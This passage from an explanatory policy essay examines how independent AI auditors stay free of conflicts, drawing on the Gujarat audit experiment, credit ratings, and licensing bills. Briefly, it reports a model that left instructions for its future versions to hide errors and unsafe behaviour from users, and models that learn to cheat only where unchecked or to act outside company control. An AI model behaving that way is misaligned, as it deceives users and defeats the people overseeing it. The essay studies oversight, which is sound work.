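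Their compromise depends on the person's role. A lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the audited company and should disclose indirect interests, such as units in a fund that owns its shares. Other members of the team could hold equity if they disclosed it. Someone who had recently left the company could work as a subcontractor on a specific technical question, but not lead the audit. They recognise that a lead auditor with no conflicts could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

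The compromise is reasonable where a colleague can check the conflicted person's work, for instance whether a set of logs is complete. It is weaker where the conclusion rests on that person's judgment. An engineer whose shares are worth several years' salary could lose more from a damaging report than they earned by writing it. Apollo Research is stricter and removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. If Apollo can follow this rule with a staff that Brundage and colleagues put at roughly 15 to 20 people, larger organisations should have to explain why they can't.

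### Accenture as evaluator and business partner

Whether Anthropic's first embedded evaluator has a conflict of interest depends heavily on which rule is applied. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the testing of Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

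Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025 Anthropic had announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice built around its Claude models. About 30,000 Accenture employees were to receive training on Claude. The companies also planned a joint product based on Claude's coding tool, along with services for banks, hospitals and governments. A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt sales of Accenture's products and embarrass the consultants who had recommended them.

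AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the forum's letter came out on the same day as the evaluation deal. A joint business group is almost certainly "significant commercial business", so the arrangement appears to fail the letter's first condition. It would probably meet AEF-1, since nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Accenture, and Accenture could disclose the partnership.

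Article 37 is harder to apply because its specific ban covers services that the auditor provides to the audited company. Accenture mostly sells Claude to other companies, which might fall outside the ban. A regulator could still rely on the general requirement that auditors have no conflicts of interest.

Accenture would easily pass a test based on revenue. It took in almost $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. If Anthropic paid it the whole $1 billion over five years, which neither company has suggested, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. Financially, Accenture could survive losing Anthropic's business more easily than a small non-profit could.

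But the people doing the work can depend on a client more than its share of the whole firm's revenue suggests. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for services other than the audit. This was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, yet Enron was a very important client for the partners in Houston who handled its account. Accenture's managers in charge of the Claude partnership may likewise care about it far more than Accenture's shareholders do. The evaluators' independence therefore depends on whether those managers have any say over the evaluators' pay, promotion or conclusions.

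There are still arguments for using Accenture. Anthropic thinks Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will inform the evaluation, and few other organisations could hire evaluators on this scale. The deal is not exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic has also brought in evaluators without this kind of tie. By mid-October it had given METR employee-level access, while its other evaluator partnerships were at an early stage with narrower access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Accenture's tests could still be valuable in this arrangement, but its approval alone should not carry much weight.

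### Goodfire, a rival's investment and a possible buyer

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, has ties to two developers. OpenAI announced it as an embedded assessor in November 2026 and has reportedly considered buying it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025.

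These ties could bias an assessor in opposite directions. A company partly owned by OpenAI's rival might gain from being too harsh on OpenAI, while a company that hoped to sell itself to OpenAI might gain from being too lenient. The two biases may not cancel out.

Bak-Coleman correctly points out that section 2.2 covers control by the developer but not by its competitors, and he uses Anthropic's investment in Goodfire as an example. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue. He accepts that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. An investor in a funding round often has little control, so the practical risk may be small. But the forum could fix the omission by adding "or its direct competitors" to section 2.2, since the checklist's question about employment already includes those words.

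When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to a company whose product competes with one under review can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. AI audits could use conflicted experts in the same way. For example, Goodfire could explain what it had found inside an OpenAI model, and another organisation could judge whether the model was safe enough.

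The possible purchase is a harder problem because a company that is only thinking about buying its assessor owns nothing yet, so ownership rules do not apply. Equity rules usually cover shares in the audited company, but here the temptation would come from shares in the assessor, whose founders and investors could profit from a generous offer. Disclosure may not be possible either, because companies normally keep takeover talks secret. A waiting period would work better. The developer could promise not to buy an assessor until at least a year after the assessor's last report, much as Article 37 makes auditors wait before selling other services.

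### Past jobs, relatives, donors and future access

Bak-Coleman illustrates his remaining objections with an invented family. A brother and sister found an AI company with their father's investment. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and uses money from their father's charity to set up an organisation to evaluate the company. During the evaluation his sister offers him a well-paid job, and he worries that a critical report would cost him both the job and future evaluations. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of this.

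Some evaluators have advised, worked for or discussed jobs with the developers they assessed. One person on the METR team that assessed Anthropic in November 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's May 2026 report on several developers, including OpenAI, but the report's checklist does not include the earlier job. A researcher who had advised OpenAI on AI persuasion later co-wrote an evaluation of GPT-4o for the non-profit Transluce. OpenAI credits the researcher in its published safety document for GPT-4o.

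AEF-1's general duty of disclosure answers part of this objection, because a job negotiation with the audited company is plainly a potential conflict, whether or not a checklist question covers it. The public learned of the negotiation Bak-Coleman cites because METR itself disclosed it, going beyond the specific question. The other METR case shows why a general duty is a weak safeguard on its own, since evaluators can reasonably disagree about whether an old job is relevant.

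Asking about recent work and pending job offers would remove most of the doubt. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. The question would also suit a field with few experts, because it would reveal former employees without excluding them. A stricter rule should apply to anyone discussing a job with the company being evaluated. Someone's past at OpenAI may be the reason they understand its systems, but job negotiations add nothing to an evaluation, and the person can step aside until they end.

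AEF-1's rules on family ties appear to cover only direct equity held by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. At most, the general duty would cover a sister who holds shares, or a husband who works for the developer but owns none. American accounting rules have long handled such cases by distinguishing immediate family from other close relatives, and the forum could do the same. It should probably not include friends and former colleagues, because the field has perhaps a few hundred full-time evaluators, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, and almost all of them would have to list nearly everyone else in it.

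Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators. He argues that AEF-1 lets evaluators leave these donors' stakes in AI companies undisclosed. David Sacks has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

METR refuses fees from AI companies and donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. The donation rule is stronger than AEF-1's ban on control, but it doesn't fully answer the point about investors, because it doesn't cover outside investors who aren't employees. METR's better defence is having many funders, including large foundations and a British government institute, which makes it harder for any one donor to influence a report.

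Bak-Coleman compares the arrangement to the relationship between oil or tobacco companies and friendly charities. The comparison is strongest where a company funds its own critics, as Philip Morris did when it paid for a foundation on smoking. A donor who owns some Anthropic shares has a weaker reason to interfere, and may give money because they worry about AI. Evaluators can't reasonably trace every donor's pension fund, but they could publish their largest donors' direct stakes so that readers wouldn't have to take the donors' motives on trust.

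AEF-1 is least able to meet the objection that evaluators hope for future access. Brundage and colleagues also worry that evaluators may avoid findings that could lose them access to a developer's next model. SecureBio's current work for Anthropic shows how this pressure can arise without bad intent. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has limited access and needs approval before it publishes. According to Reuters, Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. There is no sign that the decision will depend on how favourable the review is, but SecureBio knows that Anthropic will make it after reading the findings.

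In its letter, the forum partly addresses this problem by asking companies to embed several evaluators and not to retaliate against them. A developer can still decline to invite an evaluator back and give an ordinary reason, such as wanting different expertise. A stricter conflict-of-interest policy cannot prevent this, because the evaluator has done nothing wrong and has no tie to give up. The developer would have to accept limits on its choice of evaluators, for example by agreeing before the first evaluation to give the same organisation access to its next several models, whatever the evaluator finds.

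## Who appoints, pays and licenses the auditor

An auditor with no shares in Larkfield, no relatives there and no hope of a job may still depend on the company for next year's work. Disclosing this dependence achieves little, because everybody already knows who hired her. Lawmakers and researchers have therefore proposed changing who chooses the auditor, who pays the fee, and who decides which firms may do the work.

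### Why a company might get a lenient auditor

The case for expecting leniency rests on four premises:

1. The company chooses its auditor and can choose a different one next time.
2. The auditor wants more work from this company or from others like it.
3. Companies prefer auditors who write favourable reports.
4. A lenient report costs the auditor less than a lost client would.

If all four conditions hold, an auditor who cares only about money will be lenient. Auditors who also care about the truth may refuse to be lenient, but they will lose clients to auditors who are. Lenient auditors can therefore come to dominate a market even if most auditors started out honest.

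Frontier developers choose their auditors, and would still do so under the Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act. Auditors also need repeat business, at least when they have few other clients.

It is less certain that companies want lenient auditors. A developer that has to convince a bank, an insurer or a cautious customer gains nothing from a report they don't believe, and might pay extra for a strict auditor. But the extra fee is worthwhile only if those readers can tell strict auditors from lenient ones, which is hard when nearly every report is positive and disasters are rare.

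Much then depends on whether auditors face penalties for leniency. If somebody regularly repeats an auditor's work and punishes errors, filing a false report is a serious risk. Otherwise, an auditor can lose a client by reporting honestly and faces no penalty for being lenient. An experiment in India changed these conditions for some auditors but not others.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visited the plant three times a year, measured the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

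The system's rules already included several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified audit teams and reviewed their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to act on and barely reviewed them. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while measuring everything properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

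The researchers drew up a provisional list of 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Within each region, they randomly assigned half of the plants to a new system, then removed the plants in both groups that turned out not to need an audit. That left 473 plants, with 233 in the treatment group and 240 in a control group that kept the old system. Because the assignment was random, the new system is the most likely explanation for later differences between the groups.

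The new system had four parts:

- The researchers picked an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. The money came from the study's own budget, not from the plants.
- Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These colleges never audited plants of this kind themselves.
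- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of control plants, whose auditors did not know this might happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements in both groups.

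| | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | about 56% | about 62% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about four fifths. At control plants, which kept the old system, auditors reported that 93% met the limit for airborne dust, but re-checks found 59% above it. The auditors had placed 73% of their dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Only 19% of the re-checks fell in that range.

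Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and the difference persisted when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems. The improvement therefore did not come from recruiting better auditors. The result also counts against the theory that auditors who work closely with a client cannot be impartial, whatever their incentives.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower in the treatment group. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the result, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. But Duflo and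 colleagues had reason to think the high readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts and many of them remained above the limit. They also faced the most severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over. Honest audits changed behaviour mainly where a bad result could lead to a severe penalty. A rich developer facing a $1 million fine in Illinois is more like a plant slightly over the limit.

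### What Gujarat can and cannot tell AI regulators

The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, re-checks and the bonus. The pollution levels that treatment auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, which hints that it may have had an effect. But everyone in the treatment group received the bonus at the same time, so this comparison relies on assumptions about what would have happened without it.

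Duflo and colleagues think that the parts of the Gujarat reform depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still skip the measurements, or pass some of the fee back to the plant. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. And an auditor whom the state assigns but pays too little can't afford to do the work. Proposals for auditing AI developers often include only one or two of these parts. If a law sent developers' fees through a central fund but let developers choose their auditors, the Gujarat results would not be evidence that it would work.

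There are also far fewer AI developers to audit. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms, while only six companies signed the White House accord. If three firms were qualified to audit them, random assignment would give each firm about two clients, and every firm could expect to audit every developer again within a few years. An auditor might still hope that a gentle report would bring consulting work from the same company. It would also take many years to collect enough re-checks to tell a lenient auditor from an unlucky one.

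Frequent reassignment would also be expensive, because an AI auditor may need months to learn how a company trains, tests and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn about a client, as financial auditors do with a client's books. They also expect a good reputation to matter more where there are few audit firms, but think recent American history shows that reputation is not enough without a regulator.

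Re-checks are the hardest part of the Gujarat audits to copy for AI. In Gujarat, a technician could return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same gas. A second firm can re-check some of an AI auditor's findings by rerunning a test or looking again for a missing log, but no instrument can measure whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable.

One possible substitute comes from economic theory. Rahman (2012), whose work Duflo and colleagues cite, proposed that whoever relies on an inspector should sometimes change something at random and see whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could arrange with two trusted Larkfield employees to remove a failed test from the records that managers give the auditor. The auditor would fail by missing the gap or by noticing it and keeping quiet. Keeping the trial secret from everyone else at Larkfield would be difficult, but a few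 trials a year could reveal more than the auditors' conflict-of-interest forms.

### Credit rating agencies before 2008

Gujarat's regulator certified the auditors who were filing false reports, and something similar happened on a much larger scale in American finance. Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into packages for investors and paid the agencies to rate the packages. Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency's employee thought a package did not deserve AAA, the safest rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor.

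Government certification gave the agencies little reason to refuse. Any penalty was likely to come about a decade later and would be too small to threaten an agency's survival. An agency that stayed out of the boom would have lost market share much sooner.

Bad ratings may be honest mistakes, since many people with no ratings to sell also misjudged the housing market. But two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues found patterns that an honest mistake about house prices would not produce. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency that charges the companies it rates with one that charges investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed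 more when the agency paid by those companies probably had more business at stake.

The comparison with AI has limits. Banks regularly brought the rating agencies new packages of loans and could take the next one to another agency within days. A developer hires an auditor for months, and journalists would probably notice if it replaced one after a critical report. But the consequences of leniency may arrive even later for an auditor than they did for the agencies. Investors eventually learned that loans were bad because borrowers stopped paying, while an auditor who underestimates a small risk of catastrophe could look right for decades simply because the catastrophe has not happened.

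In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required banks to pay for ratings upfront. A bank could no longer wait to see a rating before deciding whether to pay for it, but it could still choose which agency would rate its next package of mortgages. The agreement therefore did little to reduce the agencies' incentive to please banks in order to win repeat business. Bans on results-based fees in AI auditing have the same weakness, because a developer can still choose who audits it next.

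### Who could pay instead

A developer can reasonably pay for its own audit, because the company that creates the risk then bears the cost of checking it. Developers also have the most money, and no charity in the field could match what Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend on embedded evaluation. But a developer can also use its payments to reward or punish the auditor.

Donations let an auditor work without being paid by AI companies. METR, which accepts no such payment, announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Less than two years earlier, supporters of the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, had provided roughly $17 million, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing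 control of AI.

METR has become stricter about its donors. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to gifts from employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses all donations from employees of frontier developers. By contrast, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes independent audits and whose launch Fortune (2026) reported, has accepted donations from AI company employees below executive rank.

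Philanthropy has two weaknesses as a general solution. The first is that donors can lose interest, and no law obliges them to fund an audit of every company every year. Barnes also wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring, especially because AI companies were offering such high pay. The second is that donors can't give auditors access to a company, so a company that disliked METR's conclusions could still hurt it by withholding access.

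Under an industry levy, every frontier developer would pay into a common fund by a formula, such as a share of revenue, and an independent body would spend the money on audits. If the law fixed the amount, Larkfield could not reduce its payment after a bad report. A voluntary fund would be weaker, because a handful of developers could agree to shrink it. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) contains the closest proposal from a developer. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, suggests an "industry-backed" organisation under federal oversight that would set safety standards and verify voluntary audits. The companies that most need an audit could therefore decline one.

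Funding audits through a levy doesn't determine who chooses the auditor. If Larkfield paid into the fund and then picked its own auditor, the auditor would still want Larkfield to rehire her. Having a regulator assign the auditor, as researchers did in Gujarat, would remove this incentive. But officials might use assignments politically, sending a friendly auditor to a company they liked and a hostile one to a company they didn't. Random selection from a list of qualified firms would make this harder, though officials would still decide which firms were on the list.

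LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers should have to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would put their own capital behind their assessments of risk. The insurer would choose the auditor, and could lose money by choosing a lenient one. However, a catastrophe could cost far more than any insurer could pay, and an insurer has no financial reason to worry about losses above its policy limit. Insurers also compete for customers, and could attract them with easy inspections during a long period without claims.

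| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Main pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays | The company | The auditor wants to keep the client |
| Philanthropy pays | The auditor and company agree | The auditor needs future access |
| Industry levy | Depends on the law | Companies may try to influence the body that spends the money |
| Regulator assigns | The regulator | Politicians may influence the regulator |
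| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The insurer may ignore losses above its policy limit |

The design closest to the Gujarat evidence would combine a compulsory levy, assignment of auditors by a public body, and re-checks of factual findings. Assignments would probably have to last several years. No country has tried this for AI, and in 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which anyone other than the audited company hired the auditor.

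### What a licence can add

Under licensing, the company still chooses its auditor, but only from firms that a public authority has approved. The authority can also withdraw its approval, so the auditor risks losing its license as well as the client.

Financial auditing in the United States has worked like this since 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron's accounting scandal. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit corporation that the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Firms must register with the PCAOB before they can audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The PCAOB sets auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing these companies. Compulsory fees from public companies and brokers fund most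 of the PCAOB's work.

Auditors still depend on their clients, because a committee of the company's directors hires the auditor and the company pays. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reform did not fundamentally alter auditors' incentives. But PCAOB inspectors can open an auditor's files and ask how she reached her conclusion, which makes carelessness riskier. These inspections are only partly equivalent to Gujarat's re-checks, because the inspectors review the auditor's work without redoing the whole audit. No comparable body inspects AI auditors.

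Two New York bills with the same text would create a simple form of licensing. They would require a large frontier developer to hire a "third party verifier" every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) in May, and New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) followed in July. Each went to a committee.

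Until the end of 2028, a developer could choose any verifier as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. From 1 January 2029, it could hire only accredited verifiers. A state office would have to write the accreditation rules by 1 July 2028. Applicants would need expertise in corporate compliance and frontier model safety, and would have to show that they could deal with conflicts of interest. The office could revoke an accreditation, and could bar verifiers' employees from taking jobs at frontier developers for a period after leaving the verifier.

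The New York State Senate bill would leave only six months between the deadline for the rules and the date accreditation became compulsory. If the office had approved a single firm by then, every developer would have to hire it, and if it had approved none, no developer could comply. The office would have to review its rules every year in light of changes in the market for verifiers, but the review might come too late. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the duty to hire a licensed verifier would begin up to a year after the government had licensed one with room for a new client, according to the bill text on LegiScan.

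That bill also sets stricter requirements for verifiers. An applicant would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would grant the licences, and would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to control catastrophic risk acceptably. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This rule gives verifiers a reason to document weaknesses, but it might also lead cautious ones to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make the important ones harder to find.

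The bill would separately require an annual compliance audit of developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. These auditors would not need a licence, but would face the same limits on financial interests and pay as in Illinois.

According to LawAI, Connecticut has approved a pilot for up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it, and Virginia has ordered a study. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have gone further by shielding developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards. A legal shield makes a certificate valuable to developers even if nobody trusts it, which gives them more reason to look for a lenient certifier.

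### The case for licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a version of the idea behind the FRONTIER Act in 2023, before the bill existed. Under this approach, which Hadfield calls "regulatory markets", governments decide what level of safety they want and license private regulators to achieve it, and AI developers have to buy oversight from one of them. Andrew Freedman's organisation, Fathom, has promoted a related model in state legislatures and Congress. Fathom relies on philanthropists and takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers, according to a notice beside Axios' *Bill spotlight* on its website.

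OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins in July 2026. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that if either company had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents or forced it to disclose them. Aircraft makers and drug companies do not have the last word on their own products. An imperfect verifier with access to an AI company's records would be better than none.

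They also argue that officials understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that detailed rules soon go out of date. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* therefore sets out a model in which the government defines the outcome it wants and licensed experts compete to find the best way of checking it. Elected politicians still decide how much risk society should accept. Freedman hopes this division of labour would "insulate the facts" from political fights over what to do about them.

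Competition is also supposed to improve the science. Most people who understand frontier AI safety work for developers, partly because there are few other places to do the work. If the law created steady demand for verification, engineers and security researchers could build careers outside the companies. Freedman and Hadfield think insurers would follow, because insurers currently have no trusted outside assessment to base prices on. If so, LawAI's insurance plan would also need good verifiers. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by one of Freedman's colleagues, adds that people who disagree about how fast AI should advance all need better measurements of how fast it is advancing.

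Hadfield and Freedman, who support this approach, accept in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that some tasks belong only to government. They respond to the charge that verifiers would be lenient by arguing that the government can revoke a licence, so a verifier that overlooks a danger to please one client could lose all its clients at once.

Freedman and Hadfield make a strong case against the present arrangement, in which developers decide whether to have an audit. Their case is weaker as a defence of letting developers choose the verifier, because their points about expertise, careers and insurance would all remain true if a regulator assigned verifiers to companies.

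### Scholl's objection

Scholl, an independent policy analyst who studied the economics of AI at RAND, thinks competition would discourage verifiers from being thorough. They would compete for the business of developers, who want approval quickly and cheaply. A verifier that spent an extra month looking for hidden dangers would be slower and more expensive than its rivals, and would find more problems. The sensible business strategy would be to meet only the government's minimum requirements.

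Buyers often correct this problem in other markets. A builder may want to save money on fire safety, but the building's buyer does not want it to burn down. Scholl doubts that AI customers would exert the same pressure. A company that buys access to a model cares about its features and price, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who are not customers. Some customers might even prefer a developer with a lenient verifier, because they would expect it to put more effort into useful features.

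He is also sceptical about punishment. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000. Arthur Andersen lost its clients after Enron, but governments have since been reluctant to destroy another large accounting firm because so few are left. AI verification could start with the same problem. If only three firms held licences, revoking one would leave its clients without a verifier and give the other two more power over prices. Freedman and Hadfield reply that talent is not the obstacle, because METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the big audit firms already have much of it. But Freedman also estimates that there are a few dozen outside evaluators worldwide, so replacing a verifier that lost its licence would probably take time.

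Scholl also does not expect verifiers to prevent facts from being politicized. He notes that vaccines are safe, and that the evidence has not protected them from political attack. A finding that a popular model was dangerous could be attacked in the same way, especially if the developer had paid for the report.

Parts of this objection apply less to the FRONTIER Act than to the plans Scholl was criticising, which were voluntary and offered developers some protection from lawsuits in return for joining. He complained that a verifier under Fathom's plan could punish a developer only by refusing to certify it, which would lose the verifier income, whereas Hadfield and Clark would have allowed other penalties. Under the bill on LegiScan, the largest developers would have to take part, and a verifier could refer violations to the attorney general, who could seek up to $1 million a day. The under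 secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much like a Gujarat re-check. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

The bill would still let developers choose and pay their verifiers. It would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where a victim could prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Few firms might verify frontier models without this protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But the licence would then be the main thing a careless verifier could lose, so deterring carelessness would depend heavily on the under secretary's willingness to revoke it.

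Random assignment would stop developers from seeking out lenient verifiers, but Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition meant to improve verifiers' methods, because better verifiers would not get more work. Rewarding accuracy could restore some of that incentive. In Gujarat, auditors could not compete for plants, but in the second year they could earn 50% more by being accurate than by being careless. A regulator could similarly give more assignments to verifiers whose factual findings survived re-checks, or who noticed records that it had secretly removed. Verifiers would then compete to satisfy the regulator instead of the developer. They would have less reason to compete on judging whether a model is safe enough, because nobody can yet score that judgment reliably.

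## What auditors are allowed to examine

An honest, well-paid auditor sent to Larkfield by a regulator could still miss the most dangerous thing in the company because it was outside her scope or she lacked access to it. Scope is what the audit covers, and access is what the company lets her use, such as models, code, records and conversations with staff.

Larkfield could agree to an audit of every model but then hand over only summaries of its tests, making the scope wide but the access shallow. It could also give the auditor every log for one old model and leave the new one out of the contract. Shallow access is easier to notice because the auditor knows she asked for logs and received summaries, and she can report that. If the scope is narrow, she may answer her question correctly, but readers may mistake her answer for a verdict on the whole company.

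A test of a finished model can miss what happened during training, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows. For the pre-release evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the final version, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering), a setup guide, and updated answers to a questionnaire, according to METR (2026). METR lists no earlier versions from training. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes published OpenAI findings that during training the model began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. However independent METR was, it had no direct way to see this unless OpenAI mentioned it in the questionnaire.

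Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. It wants outsiders to assess the training run too, including checkpoints (copies of the model saved along the way), the tasks and rewards that shaped the model, and the developer's response to warning signs. Suppose a developer notices its model cheating on one task and trains it until the cheating stops. The model may have stopped cheating altogether or learned to cheat only where nobody checks, and the finished model could pass the same tests in either case.

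Even a thorough study of training covers only the model. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which people examine one part of a company and treat the result as a judgment on all of it. For example, Larkfield's model might refuse every request about weapons while thieves copy it from a badly protected server. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to consider a company's software, hardware and management together, and to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. One audit can cover less if others cover the rest.

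METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had a wider scope, covering the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally and the risk that these agents could start operating outside the company's control. Testing the models on sale could not have assessed that risk.

### The four assurance levels

Two audits with the same scope can justify different amounts of confidence, depending on how much the auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe this difference with four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At each higher level, an auditor needs more evidence, which could include a model's internal workings, training processes, the allocation of computing power, management records and staff interviews.

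An AAL-1 audit covers a particular system over a limited time, and its conclusions mainly concern that system's properties. At Larkfield, the auditor could check whether the test results she received supported the company's conclusion about its model, but not whether managers had left a failed test out of the file.

At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements, and assesses risks across the company. She might compare the file with records of computing use and find that Larkfield ran eleven tests but reported ten. This comparison would catch a careless omission and probably many deliberate ones. She could still miss an omission if several managers had also altered the computing records.

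AAL-3 and AAL-4 require the auditor to rely on still fewer assumptions and to examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. She could rule out deception serious enough to change her conclusions only at AAL-4, which involves continuous verification. She would need a way to confirm that Larkfield's records were complete without trusting the people who keep them. Brundage and colleagues say that neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

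A January 2026 paper recommends AAL-1, then the best existing practice, as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The access that Anthropic gave METR in October looks closer to AAL-2, since it extends to internal systems and staff. It is still far from AAL-4, because METR depends on Anthropic for most of what it sees.

An audit's conclusion can also go out of date, because a company can change a model, or the software around it, days after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as management, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for what changes daily.

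### Why deeper access makes tests more accurate

An evaluator can miss a dangerous ability that a model has (a false negative) or report one that it lacks or has only weakly (a false positive). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that better access reduces both kinds of error. They divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time to evaluate it.

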